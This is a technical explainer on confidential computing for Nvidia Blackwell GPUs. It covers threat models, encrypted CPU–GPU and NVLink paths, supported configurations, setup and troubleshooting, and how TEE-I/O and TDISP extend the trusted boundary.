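# Confidential computing and TEE-I/O on Nvidia Blackwell GPUs

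## What confidential computing protects on a GPU

Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data from whoever runs the computer that is processing it. Encryption has long protected data on disks and data crossing networks, but not data in use, because a processor has to work on readable values, and whoever controls the machine can read them too. CPU makers were the first to protect data in use. Nvidia followed with its Hopper generation of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for large AI models, and gave early users access to the feature in July 2023. Blackwell, the next generation, also has the feature and encrypts a link that Hopper leaves unencrypted.

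A company that has trained a language model may want to serve it to customers from a rented server with eight GPUs without trusting the server's owner, who might copy the model or read what customers type. The model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, travel to the server over an encrypted connection and can be stored there on an encrypted disk. The company's program then decrypts them into main memory, copies them across PCIe (the standard link between a CPU and attached devices) and spreads them over the memory of the eight GPUs. Prompts follow much the same route, and answers return along it. While the model runs, the GPUs also exchange intermediate results over NVLink, Nvidia's own fast link between GPUs.

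On an ordinary rented server, all of this is exposed. The company's program runs in a virtual machine, and the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server among several virtual machines, can read any of their memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026), a security study from IBM Research and Ohio State University, describes how an administrator can also read and change a GPU's control registers and memory through address windows that the card exposes on PCIe. Someone with physical access to the machine can put a bus analyser, a common debugging instrument, between the CPU and the card and record the traffic. By 2021, researchers had shown that snooping on memory and PCIe traffic could be enough to reconstruct a deep learning model.

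The adversary is usually called the host, which means the hypervisor, the operating system underneath it, and the people who administer the physical server.

### Three guarantees

In *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, defines confidential computing as computation in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor or machine that outside software, including the host's, cannot read or alter. The Consortium's outsiders include other programs on the server, the hypervisor, system administrators, the service provider and the owner of the hardware.

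For the company in the example, confidentiality means that the owner cannot read the weights, prompts or answers. Integrity means that the owner cannot change them or the program. Confidentiality depends on integrity, because an owner who could edit the code could make it send the weights out. Integrity also gives the company grounds to believe the answers, since the owner cannot swap in a cheaper model.

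Attestation is evidence, signed by the hardware, of a system's identity and loaded software. A remote party checks it before sending anything secret. Without it, the company would have only the owner's word that the machine was protected. The Consortium lists attestation as an optional property of a TEE, but its definition of confidential computing requires attestation.

These protections are built into hardware because any layer of software is only as secure as the layers below it, and the owner controls those layers. Homomorphic encryption avoids the need for trusted hardware by keeping data encrypted throughout the computation, so even the processor never holds it in readable form. However, the Consortium rates it low on speed and notes that by itself it cannot show that the operator ran the right computation.

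### Extending the boundary from the CPU to the GPU

A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts to protect it from the host. Intel's technology for this is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The CPU holds a separate temporary key for each CVM, and an engine in its memory controller encrypts data written to the memory chips and decrypts it when it is read back. The hypervisor can still start and stop the CVM but cannot read the data inside it.

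The boundary includes only the CPU and the CVM's private memory. Disk controllers and network cards are outside it, so software in the CVM encrypts any data that has to leave and puts the ciphertext in shared memory, where the device can fetch it. This is enough for a disk, which only stores the bytes it receives, but a GPU has to compute on them. The weights and prompts must therefore be in GPU memory as plaintext, so the boundary has to include the GPU.

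In confidential mode, which an operator switches on before the GPU boots, the GPU accepts work only over protected channels. Nvidia has published little about the internals. Gu and colleagues inferred them on an H100, a Hopper data-centre GPU, by adding monitoring code to Nvidia's open-source driver modules and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents. In this mode, most of the GPU's memory, perhaps 90%, becomes a protected region that the host cannot address. Once a compute engine has accessed this region, the hardware blocks that engine from reaching any memory outside it. Copy engines, which move data, encrypt whatever they carry out of the region, and decrypt and check whatever they bring in. The Nvidia driver inside the CVM negotiates the keys for this traffic with the GPU at start-up.

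Gu and colleagues also measured how much of the H100 the host could still see. Their program read the whole 16 MB space of control registers, four bytes at a time, with confidential mode off and then on. The share of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% with the mode off to 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, with it on. No public document explains what those fields contain, and the researchers ask Nvidia to say why the host needs them.

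The company still has to trust much of what is inside the boundary, including the CPU maker, Nvidia, the firmware Nvidia signs, the driver, and all the software the company itself loads into the CVM. Most of the Nvidia code is closed source. An outsider can check that a GPU runs the firmware Nvidia approved, but can hardly check the firmware itself.

### Who is shut out

A threat model states which attacks a design should stop. The threat model in Nvidia's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), includes software attacks, the reinstallation of old and vulnerable software, the replay of recorded messages, attacks on the cryptography, and "basic physical attacks". The attacker may therefore be the host, with control of the server's boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor. It may record and alter PCIe traffic, try to load its own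 firmware onto the GPU, or detach the GPU from one CVM and hand it to another.

Confidential computing has a specific defence against each of those moves. The GPU runs only firmware with a valid Nvidia signature. After a reset, it wipes its protected memory and deletes the session keys before that memory becomes visible again, so no data is left for the next tenant. The barriers that stop the hypervisor also stop other tenants using the server at the same time.

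Whether protection against a physical attack is in scope depends on how much effort the attack takes. Nvidia aims to protect against interposers, which are devices that sit on a bus, such as PCIe or the connection to main memory, and copy the traffic. The Consortium also includes attacks that extract data from chilled memory chips or plug hostile devices into a port. Both exclude long, invasive work on the chips. For a GPU, the relevant case is opening the package to probe the wiring between the processor and its memory, which *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) calls highly impractical. An attempt could well destroy the chip.

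This exclusion is in some tension with a design meant to shut out the server's owner, who has the most time alone with the hardware. The Consortium says it aims to make attacks economically or logically unviable, and it concedes that states and some academic institutions weigh the costs differently. The exclusion hardly matters to a company guarding customer data against a nosy cloud administrator, but it matters a great deal if the model weights are valuable enough for an intelligence service to spend months on one server.

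### What the design does not promise

Confidential computing does not protect availability. The host can cut the power, take away the network or refuse to start the CVM, and no CPU or GPU feature prevents this. But the host cannot use an outage to expose data because, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the keys are stored in slots that the hypervisor cannot reach, and the hardware destroys them when the CVM shuts down or the GPU resets.

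The hardware also doesn't correct the tenant's mistakes. If the company's serving program writes prompts to an unencrypted log outside the CVM, the owner can read the log. If a customer exploits a flaw in the program to take over the CVM, they can also control the GPU, because the CVM has full privileges to configure it. Flaws in lower layers of the system are a risk too. A valid signature shows that firmware came from the vendor, but the firmware may still have bugs, and Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers on security flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX.

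Side channels, which let an attacker infer secrets from timing, power draw or traffic patterns without reading the data, are harder to classify. The Consortium's example is a cryptographic routine that performs one operation for each 0 in a secret key and two for each 1, so anyone who can measure the processor's power use can work out the key. The programmer can prevent this by adding a dummy operation for each 0, so the Consortium treats defence as a shared responsibility of chip makers, software vendors and application developers.

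Nvidia closes several such routes in confidential mode. It disables the GPU's performance counters and hardware debugging port, and it limits the server's remote-management controller to anonymous health readings. Gu and colleagues still found leaks on the H100. The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU's control processor, but most of the accompanying metadata stays readable in shared memory. The host can follow the status of commands and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop some by changing the queue pointers. Gu and colleagues also timed 4,394 small memory transfers between the driver and that processor. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took longer, so an observer could learn something about a transfer's size from its timing.

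These leaks are modest, and none exposed weights or prompts. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia. The study's limits matter more than the leaks. The researchers tested Hopper, not Blackwell, with drivers from the 550 and 570 series. They also could not reach a conclusion about the path that carries most weights and prompts, which runs through CUDA, Nvidia's closed-source programming layer. They saw the CUDA driver fetch encryption keys and inferred the rest of how the path works.

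### The four paths

In the example, the secrets pass through four places where the host or a person with a probe might access them: the CPU's memory, the link between the CPU and GPU, the GPU's memory, and the links between GPUs.

Nvidia encrypts data on the links using AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. This encryption method uses a secret key and a number that must never repeat under that key to turn data into ciphertext and compute a short tag from the result. The receiver, which has the same key, recomputes the tag and rejects the message if anyone has altered it, so a single operation protects both secrecy and integrity. Each end of Nvidia's channels also keeps its own count of the messages, so a recorded message fails the check if an attacker sends it again.

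| Path | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | The CPU encrypts the CVM's memory (TDX or SEV-SNP) | Same |
| CPU–GPU link | Software encryption with AES-GCM, through shared staging memory | Same, or encryption in the PCIe hardware where the CPU, firmware and driver all support it |
| GPU memory | A firewall blocks access; no encryption | Same |
| GPU–GPU link (NVLink) | No encryption; the multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, gives all eight GPUs to one tenant | Encryption of NVLink traffic, for up to eight GPUs in one CVM |

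The rows on the links follow Nvidia's white paper. The information on GPU memory comes from Gu and colleagues for Hopper and from *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), a performance study by two engineers at Phala, for Blackwell.

The first row does not depend on the GPU. In the third, both generations leave the data readable inside the chip package, where only the invasive attacks that the threat model excludes could reach it. The clear change is in the last row. A tenant with eight Hopper GPUs is safe from other tenants on NVLink because there are none on the board, but anyone able to tap the links would find plaintext. Blackwell encrypts this traffic, so a tenant no longer needs the whole board to protect it and can take a smaller group of GPUs. The host still runs the software that programs the NVLink switches, and Yin and Wang point out that the tenant has no signed evidence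 of what that software is.

### Nvidia's two claims for Blackwell

Nvidia calls Blackwell "the first TEE-I/O capable GPU in the industry" on its product page for the architecture. TEE-I/O lets a device join a CVM's trusted boundary and access the CVM's memory directly, without a staging area. Nvidia also advertises "nearly identical throughput performance compared to unencrypted modes".

Gu and colleagues read the release notes of Nvidia's driver 590 and found that Blackwell, like Hopper, still moved its encrypted data through staging buffers. They also found that Linux had only just gained initial support for PCIe link encryption, in the version of February 2026. At that date, the word "capable" in the first claim described the chip, but not yet a system that a customer could run.

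Nvidia's second claim does not specify a workload or configuration, and independent measurements support it only in some cases. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) report that language-model inference on the B200, a Blackwell data-centre GPU, loses about 1–3% of its performance with a careful set-up and 30–40% with unmodified standard software. Yin and Wang, on two other Blackwell models, measured losses of 13–27% when serving language models, although matrix multiplication on the B300 GPU itself ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. The claim is accurate for the arithmetic, but for a model in service its accuracy depends on how the software moves data and commands between the CPU and the GPU.

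## Choosing a supported system and turning confidential mode on

The company in the example needs to rent a server with Blackwell GPUs whose CPU supports CVMs and whose firmware, host kernel, virtual machine software and GPU driver are versions that work together. Nvidia's set-up manual, *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (Nertney, 2026), explains that vendors have so far tested different combinations, so Nvidia supports only the specific ones it lists.

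### Supported GPUs, CPUs and drivers

Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* (2025) announced general availability of confidential computing on the B200 in August 2025, with driver branch 580, but for only one GPU per CVM. The same release added the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a PCIe card, with the same limit. Using several B200s in one CVM required a later driver. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption*, someone replying for Nvidia promised the feature for an upcoming release, and a user later reported eight-GPU B200 systems running on driver 590 with encrypted NVLink.

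By April 2026, Nertney's guide covered all three configurations. Nvidia also publishes a reference architecture for confidential containers, which uses Kubernetes, a common system for managing software across many servers, to run containerised programs inside CVMs. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for version 1.0.0, the first generally available release, list the same three Blackwell configurations. A May 2026 draft of the notes for version 1.1.0 adds the B300.

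| System | GPUs per CVM | CPU protection | Driver branch | Status and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | One | TDX or SEV-SNP | 580 | General availability, August 2025 |
| B200 | Up to eight | TDX or SEV-SNP | 590 | In the deployment guide, April 2026; general availability in container release 1.0.0 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | One | TDX or SEV-SNP | 580 | Added August 2025; general availability in container release 1.0.0 |
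| B300 | One or several | TDX or SEV-SNP | Not stated | In the draft notes for container release 1.1.0, May 2026 |
| GB200 and GB300 racks | None listed | None listed | None listed | Absent from the deployment guide and both container releases |

The only preview among these releases concerns software: Nvidia offers the container architecture on Red Hat's OpenShift as a technology preview.

Unlike the B200, the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic to and from its memory. Its memory chips are outside the GPU package, where a probe could reach them more easily. Nvidia lists only the Server Edition as supported, so the workstation card with almost the same name may not work.

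For the CPU, Nertney lists Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids and AMD's Milan, Genoa and Turin. The container notes leave out Turin. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* uses two AMD EPYC 9555 processors and labels them Genoa, but they may be Turin parts, because Genoa part numbers end in 4 by Nertney's numbering. Anyone offered a Turin server should therefore ask which software stack its owner has validated.

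On AMD machines, the version of SEV matters too. Nertney's example launch script can start a CVM with SEV or either of its successors, SEV-ES and SEV-SNP. Nvidia's white paper requires only SEV but recommends SEV-SNP, because it also defends against attacks on memory integrity. If a provider claims only "AMD SEV", its customers should ask whether the host could still alter the CVM's memory.

Nvidia has released more drivers since these documents appeared, including *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)* (2026) on 3 August. A newer driver may not be supported, so operators should check the exact combination of GPU, firmware and driver in NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*. They also need to control which driver version the package manager installs. From branch 590, the Ubuntu driver packages no longer have the branch number in their names, and Nertney points to separate pinning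 packages that keep a machine on a chosen version.

### The status of Grace Blackwell racks

The GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 racks each combine 72 Blackwell GPUs with 36 of Nvidia's Grace CPUs. The GPUs are the same generation as those in the table, but Grace is an Arm processor, so it has neither Intel's TDX nor AMD's SEV-SNP. Arm has defined its own equivalent, the Confidential Compute Architecture, but neither the deployment guide nor the container notes list it as an option.

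Without a supported CVM, a Grace host could read the weights and prompts in CPU memory before they reached the GPU. Grace also connects to the GPU through NVLink-C2C, a chip-to-chip link that lets each processor use the other's memory, whereas the supported systems move encrypted data over PCIe. A working B200 configuration is therefore not evidence that a GB200 rack can protect the same data.

On its Confidential AI Solutions page, Nvidia claims support across the "Rubin, Blackwell, and Hopper" platforms. It describes protection for an entire rack, including the CPUs and links, only for the next-generation Vera Rubin NVL72, which replaces the Grace CPU with Vera.

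Some sellers claim more. Supermicro's *Secure AI* says both the B300 server and the GB300 NVL72 have Nvidia confidential computing. The draft container notes support the claim for the B300. For the GB300, Supermicro names the CPU protection as "Intel TDX or AMD SEV", but that rack's Grace CPUs have neither. Supermicro also claims that its systems "fully leverage" TEE-I/O, but the release notes for the B200 and RTX PRO 6000 still describe bounce buffers.

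The one hint that Grace Blackwell might be supported is a reply in another forum thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*. It confirmed that Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computer, which uses the small Grace Blackwell chip called the GB10, has no support, but added that the restriction was specific to the GB10. That does not establish support for the GB200, so the company should treat these racks as unsupported until Nvidia lists one with a named CPU protection.

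### Preparing the server

According to Nertney, the owner's staff choose and configure the hardware and prepare the host, and the tenant's staff usually take over once they can log in to the CVM. The owner, whom the design treats as untrusted, therefore turns the protection on. The tenant cannot prevent the owner from skipping a step, but it can check the result by attestation before sending its model.

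Nvidia also offers an arrangement in which the tenant runs the whole host. According to its confidential computing documentation page, the infrastructure owner then stays outside the trusted boundary, but the tenant's own host software and administrators are inside it. The procedure below covers the more common case, a CVM on someone else's host.

Setup starts in the server's BIOS, the firmware that configures the machine before the operating system loads. On an Intel server, the administrator enables memory encryption, TDX and the loader for the TDX module, which is Intel's firmware for managing CVMs. TDX also needs some of the CPU's memory-encryption keys, so the setting that divides them must not be zero. On an AMD server, the administrator enables memory encryption, SEV-SNP and the IOMMU, the unit that controls which memory a device may access. Another setting divides the CPU's virtual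 machine identifiers between plain SEV and the newer SEV-ES and SEV-SNP. Nertney's example leaves identifiers 1 to 99 for the newer versions, so that host can run at most 99 of those CVMs at once.

Next, the administrator sets up the host's operating system. In August 2025, an Intel host still needed a specially modified Linux kernel, but the 2026 guide uses Ubuntu 25.10 for both Intel and AMD. The administrator adds a TDX option to the kernel's start-up settings on Intel, reboots, and checks the kernel log. The log should show that the TDX module has initialised on Intel, or that SEV-SNP is enabled on AMD.

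If the firmware is too old, an AMD host logs that SEV-SNP needs firmware version 1.51 or later, and an Intel host logs a failed "SEAMCALL", a call to the TDX module. The administrator can fix either fault by installing newer firmware and rebooting.

The administrator must also block Nvidia's driver from loading on the host, because the CVM cannot use the GPU if the host's driver claims it first. The administrator also attaches the GPU to VFIO, a Linux driver that reserves a device so that the host can assign it to a virtual machine.

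### Switching the mode and starting the CVM

The GPU has its own setting for confidential mode. An operator with administrator rights turns it on from the host by running a script from Nvidia's `gpu-admin-tools` package with the option `--set-cc-mode=on`. A second option resets the GPU so that the new mode takes effect. The setting persists through reboots and power cuts until someone turns it off.

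The script does not work if the host has started in Secure Boot mode, which allows only signed software to load. Nertney suggests turning Secure Boot off in the BIOS or running the script from inside a virtual machine. The tenant's protection does not depend on Secure Boot on the host, since the design assumes a hostile host, but an owner who relies on Secure Boot for other reasons has to plan for this.

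The script can set each GPU separately, but the container architecture requires every GPU on the host to be in confidential mode, so an owner who uses it cannot keep some GPUs for ordinary customers. A host that gives a CVM several Blackwell GPUs also needs Fabric Manager, the software that configures the NVLink switches.

The host then starts the CVM with QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines, and attaches the GPU to a virtual PCIe port. This setup, called passthrough, gives the CVM exclusive use of the whole physical GPU. For Intel, Nertney replaces the function that attaches GPUs in a script from Intel and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, and then runs the script. For AMD, the administrator installs Ubuntu 24.04 in the virtual machine with SEV-SNP off, then restarts the machine with SEV-SNP on. The guest's kernel log should list Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP among its active memory-encryption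 features.

These instructions suit a developer who controls the whole machine better than the company in the example. The Intel image comes with the root password 123456, which Nertney advises changing after the first boot. Changing the password does not undo other changes that a hostile host might have made while building the image. The company should build the image itself and use attestation to check that the host started that image.

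### Starting the driver and admitting work

From here on, the tenant works inside the CVM. Intel's script fully prepares the guest, but on AMD the tenant has to configure Linux to load two cryptographic modules before the Nvidia driver, which needs them to establish its protected session with the GPU. The tenant then installs the CUDA toolkit and the open-source version of Nvidia's kernel driver.

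When the driver loads, it sets up a session with the GPU using SPDM, a standard protocol for identifying devices and agreeing on keys. The session's keys last only as long as the driver holds them. The driver normally shuts the GPU down when no program is using it, which in confidential mode would destroy the keys, and the GPU will not open a second session until a reset has wiped it. To prevent this, the tenant runs a background program, `nvidia-persistenced`, in persistence mode to keep the driver active. Without it, a GPU can work normally for the first program and be unavailable to the next.

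The tenant can now query the GPU with `nvidia-smi conf-compute -f`, which should return "CC status: ON". This is only a quick check because the output is unsigned. To get signed evidence, the tenant runs Nvidia's attestation tool.

The GPU still refuses work at this stage because its ready state starts at off, which is meant to keep anyone from sending it data before checking it. A successful attestation sets the state to ready if the tenant runs the tool as root. The tenant can also set it by hand with `nvidia-smi conf-compute -srs 1`, even if the GPU hasn't passed any check. The ready state is therefore weak evidence that a GPU passed attestation, even if a provider offers it as proof.

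### What stops working

Nvidia advertises "No Code Changes" for confidential computing, but the FAQ on the same page limits the promise to "many supported workloads". Nvidia's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) and the August 2025 release notes describe most of the exceptions.

| Function | In confidential mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel profiling with Nvidia's Nsight tools | Blocked | The hardware counters could reveal what a workload is doing |
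| CUDA event timing | Inaccurate; Nvidia advises against it | Not explained in the guide |
| Pinning existing host buffers | The call returns an error | The GPU cannot directly read the CVM's private memory |
| GPUDirect RDMA, direct transfers between GPU memory and a network card | Unsupported | The network card is outside the trusted boundary |
| Sharing memory with graphics software or other external resources | The call returns an error | Nvidia does not let outside resources interact with the TEE |
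| Copies between host memory and CUDA arrays, which hold image-like data | The call returns an error | The GPU might have to rearrange the data during the encrypted copy |
| Sharing a GPU through MPS or MIG | Unsupported | Not explained in the guide |

Besides "on" and "off", the mode switch has a third position, "devtools", which keeps the encrypted paths but turns the performance counters back on. Developers can use it to profile and tune a program before moving to full confidential mode. In devtools mode the GPU is ready for work from the start, but it fails attestation, so a provider cannot pass it off as a protected GPU.

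The loss of event timing is easier to miss, because the timing function may still return a number. Nvidia listed the function as unsupported in August 2025, and later that year its operations guide described it as inaccurate. Many benchmarks use it to time GPU work, so their results could be wrong in confidential mode. It is safer to wait until the GPU has finished and read the time from the CPU's clock.

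Pinning normally fixes a buffer in the CPU's physical memory so that the GPU can copy it directly. Programs often do this to speed up transfers, and some of Nvidia's own libraries depend on it. The release notes warn that Nvidia Performance Primitives, a library for image and signal processing, might not work in confidential mode for this reason. Programs can still use managed memory, which the driver moves between CPU and GPU automatically. In confidential mode, the driver encrypts each page and stages it through bounce buffers.

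The loss of GPUDirect RDMA most affects models spread over several servers. Normally a network card can read data directly from one server's GPU and send it to another. In confidential mode the data has to pass through the CVM first, which adds copies and encryption. The company in the example serves its model from one machine, so the loss has little effect on it.

Without MPS, which lets several processes share a GPU, or MIG, which divides one GPU into smaller isolated ones, a tenant with a small model has to take a whole GPU. According to the August 2025 notes, a later release might support MPS.

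Other restrictions affect fewer programs or only slow them down. Programmatic Dependent Launch, which lets one piece of GPU work begin before the previous one ends, still gives correct results, but the work no longer overlaps unless the program uses CUDA graphs. Nvidia also drops its usual compatibility between different versions of CUDA and the driver, so a container with a newer toolkit may not run on an older driver. A bug in driver branch 580 limits Blackwell to 190 video-decoding sessions if they share one CUDA context (the driver's record of a program's state on the GPU) and to 28 if each has its own.

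Confidential mode also reserves about 700 MB of memory on a B200, less than 1% of the total. This matters only when a model and its working data almost fill the GPU.

### Common faults and their signs

If the CVM fails to start on a host that seems to have enough memory, an old version of QEMU may be the cause. Older versions require the host to have twice as much memory as it gives to its virtual machines. Ubuntu 25.10 includes the fix, so anyone on an earlier release must either update QEMU or leave half the server's memory unused.

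The `reboot` command ends a CVM instead of restarting it. This is expected because the CPU's protection does not allow a restart in place. The host has to launch the CVM again, and the tenant then has to repeat attestation because the new CVM has a new session with the GPU.

On AMD systems, the GPU may not appear properly inside the guest because the virtual firmware sometimes cannot assign addresses to a device with as much memory as a data-centre GPU. Nertney's workaround is to add `pci=realloc,nocrs` to the guest's kernel settings, which makes Linux assign the addresses itself.

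If the GPU is visible but no program will run, the tenant should check the ready state with `nvidia-smi conf-compute -q`. "Not Ready" usually means that nobody has completed attestation or set the state by hand. Setting the state back to zero after attestation is worse, because the driver then fails to load and the only remedy is to reset the whole virtual machine.

The hardest fault to spot is a GPU that shows 100% utilisation but delivers low throughput until a reboot. Utilisation measures how much of the time the GPU had work running, not how much work it completed, so monitoring that checks only this number will show the machine as healthy. Operators can catch the fault by measuring tokens per second on a fixed test after each start and comparing the result with an earlier run on the same server. They should do this before blaming low throughput on encryption, because a stuck GPU can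 look like a large confidential-computing overhead.

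## Protecting traffic between the CPU and the GPU

On the Blackwell systems that Nvidia supports, software protects the weights, prompts, answers and commands that cross PCIe. The driver encrypts data inside the CVM and passes it to the GPU through bounce buffers, which are shared memory outside the CVM's protection. TEE-I/O would move the encryption into the PCIe hardware and let the GPU read the CVM's memory directly.

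### Why the GPU cannot read the CVM's memory

A GPU normally fetches data by direct memory access (DMA), reading main memory without involving the CPU's cores. On an ordinary server, the host programs the IOMMU, which controls that access, so a hostile host could give one of its own devices access to a tenant's memory.

TDX and SEV-SNP prevent this by dividing a CVM's memory into private and shared pages. As Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, a device can reach only the shared pages, even if the IOMMU is set to allow more. The rule covers every device because, without a further protocol, the CPU cannot distinguish a genuine GPU from hardware the host has substituted for it. The rule also protects the CVM from a faulty or malicious GPU.

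### Agreeing on keys

The driver and the GPU agree on keys in the SPDM session that begins when the driver loads. The GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor that manages the GPU, responds on the GPU's behalf. In a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, each side sends a public value computed from a secret random number, then combines the other side's public value with its own secret, and both get the same result. The host relays and can read the messages, but it cannot compute that result from the public values.

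A host could place itself between the CPU and the GPU by negotiating separately with each. SPDM guards against this by letting the device sign its part of the exchange with a key tied to its certificate. This works only if someone checks the certificate, which is part of attestation.

The driver and the GPU then derive a separate key for each kind of traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys on the H100. Of these, 32 belong to eight copy engines, each with one key per direction for ordinary programs and another per direction for the kernel driver. Six more protect traffic with the GSP. The last six belong to SEC2, a security processor on the GPU that decrypts data and checks signed commands.

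In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described automatic key replacement during a session, but according to Nvidia's release notes from that month, Blackwell did not yet support it. An attacker who records traffic for months would then have a large amount of ciphertext under one key, and AES-GCM's safety margin shrinks as that amount grows. For Hopper's multi-GPU mode, which has the same limitation, Nvidia advises restarting the CVM to get new keys, and a restart should also replace the keys on Blackwell.

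### The path of a tensor

Suppose the company's program asks CUDA to copy a tensor of model weights from the CVM's private memory to the GPU.

1. The CUDA driver, which runs as part of the program, gets a copy engine's key from the kernel driver.
2. It divides the tensor into pieces and encrypts each one on the CPU with AES-GCM, producing ciphertext and a tag.
3. It writes the ciphertext and the tag into a bounce buffer in shared memory.
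4. The copy engine reads the buffer over PCIe, checks the tag, and decrypts the piece into the GPU's protected memory.
5. The GPU writes an encrypted completion signal to shared memory. The driver decrypts the signal and can then reuse the buffer.

An answer travels the other way: the copy engine encrypts it and the CPU decrypts it.

Gu and colleagues had to infer the CUDA part of this path, but Asad and Grunseid provide some direct evidence from a B200. They probed the decryption function in OpenSSL, an encryption library, while 8.25 GiB of data moved from the GPU to the CPU. They recorded 17,505 calls that handled 8.44 GiB, or about 517 KB per call, which matches the size of the bounce buffers. If copies to the GPU use pieces of the same size, a 1 GiB tensor needs roughly 2,000 of them.

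Asad and Grunseid also found that GPU traffic does not use the Linux kernel's bounce buffers, which carry the CVM's disk and network data. Enlarging those buffers is therefore unlikely to speed up GPU copies. A newer encryption library is more likely to help. Nvidia's operations guide recommends OpenSSL 3.5.0 or later, which uses the CPU's AVX-512 instructions, and says that designs based on bounce buffers gain the most from it.

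Without confidential mode, a copy engine moves data in the background while the CPU does other work. With bounce buffers, a CPU core has to encrypt every byte, and Asad and Grunseid found that only about one core per GPU did this at a time. Yin and Wang found that a copy also blocks the program that requested it, even if the program asked for a background copy.

### The path of a kernel submission

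Without confidential mode, the driver sends the GPU instructions by writing a list of commands in main memory, adding the list's address and length to a queue, and writing to a register called the doorbell. The GPU then fetches the commands. In confidential mode, the GPU cannot read a queue in private memory, and the host could edit a queue in shared memory.

The kernel driver sends management commands to the GSP over an encrypted channel. At start-up, the driver sets aside shared memory for a command queue, a status queue and a table of their addresses. To send a command, it encrypts the contents in private memory, adds a header with a sequence number and a checksum, and copies the encrypted command and header into the command queue. The GSP checks the checksum and the authentication tag, decrypts and executes the command, then returns an encrypted result through the status queue.

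Researchers disagree about whether GPU kernel submissions pass through the GSP channel. Asad and Grunseid say that every submission does, and that this explains the roughly 12 microseconds of extra time per submission on a B200. They base this on a trace of the program's calls into the operating system, which showed commands passing through the kernel driver. Gu and colleagues found that the GSP communicates only with the kernel driver, while the CUDA driver handles most of a GPU kernel launch by itself. The CUDA driver contacted the kernel driver mainly to start up, create channels, fetch keys and free memory.

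Gu and colleagues suspect that CUDA uses a scheme like the one they traced for managed memory. In that scheme, SEC2 first checks signed commands that create 16 launch channels with queues in the GPU's protected memory. To submit work, the driver encrypts its commands and writes them to shared memory. A launch channel runs a fixed routine that decrypts a second routine into protected memory. The second routine decrypts the driver's commands, puts them in a protected queue and starts them on another copy engine. A paired channel then resets the launch channel for the next submission.

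This chain could explain a slow submission without any message to the GSP. The two studies also tested different GPUs and drivers, so Nvidia may have changed the route. Asad and Grunseid's measurement of the delay is sound, but their attribution of it to the GSP is less certain. Under either explanation, the commands are encrypted and protected against alteration.

### What the host still sees

Encryption hides a message's content but not the fact that the CVM sent it. The host controls the shared pages, so it can see when the driver fills a buffer and how much data it writes. The host could use this to estimate a model's size as the model loads. While the model is serving, the timing of small copies back to the CPU might reveal the length of each answer, though this is an inference that neither study tested.

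The metadata that Gu and colleagues found readable on the GSP channel includes a 129-entry address table whose first entry is the table's own address. A host can find the table by scanning the CVM's memory for a page that begins with its own address, and can then use the table to locate every message in both queues. If a command takes up more than one queue element, the host can identify its type with high accuracy from the number of elements alone, which is in the command's header.

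SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so its completion signals reach shared memory unprotected. The host can read them and might be able to forge them. The host can read the driver's commands to SEC2 too, but they contain no secrets, and SEC2 rejects any that the host has altered. The host can also read a pointer that moves whenever the GPU reports a memory fault, but Gu and colleagues consider the risk low because faults are rare.

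### How TEE-I/O works

TEE-I/O relies on three protocols: SPDM identifies the device, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe link, and the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) controls when the device enters and leaves the trusted boundary. A trusted security manager on the CPU side runs these protocols with a counterpart inside the GPU. The host's operating system carries the messages but does not hold the keys.

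1. **Identify.** The CPU's security manager opens an SPDM session with the GPU and collects its certificates and measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and settings.
2. **Encrypt the link.** The two managers agree on IDE keys and load them into the PCIe ports at each end. The ports then encrypt outgoing packets and check incoming ones without any help from software.
3. **Lock.** The host assigns the GPU to the CVM, and the GPU freezes the settings that determine where its registers appear and how it reaches memory.
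4. **Inspect.** The CVM gets the certificates, the measurements and a report on the locked interface, and compares them with what it expects.
5. **Accept.** If the CVM is satisfied, it asks the security manager to start the interface. The CPU then allows the GPU to access private pages.
6. **Transfer.** The GPU's copy engine reads the tensor straight from private memory. The CPU's memory controller decrypts it, the PCIe port encrypts it for the journey, and the port on the GPU decrypts it again.

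The configuration has to be locked before the CVM inspects it. Otherwise the host could show the CVM a safe configuration and change it after the CVM had accepted it. PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains the PCIe standard, defines four states that enforce this order.

| TDISP state | What it means | How the device leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| `CONFIG_UNLOCKED` | The host can configure the device, which must not handle the CVM's data | A lock request moves it to `CONFIG_LOCKED` |
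| `CONFIG_LOCKED` | The settings are frozen and the CVM can inspect them | A start request moves it to `RUN`, if it includes the one-time number that the device issued when it locked |
| `RUN` | The device can exchange private data with the CVM | A stop request returns it to `CONFIG_UNLOCKED` |
| `ERROR` | Someone changed a locked setting, or the link lost its encryption, and the device protects the CVM's data from access | A stop request returns it to `CONFIG_UNLOCKED` |

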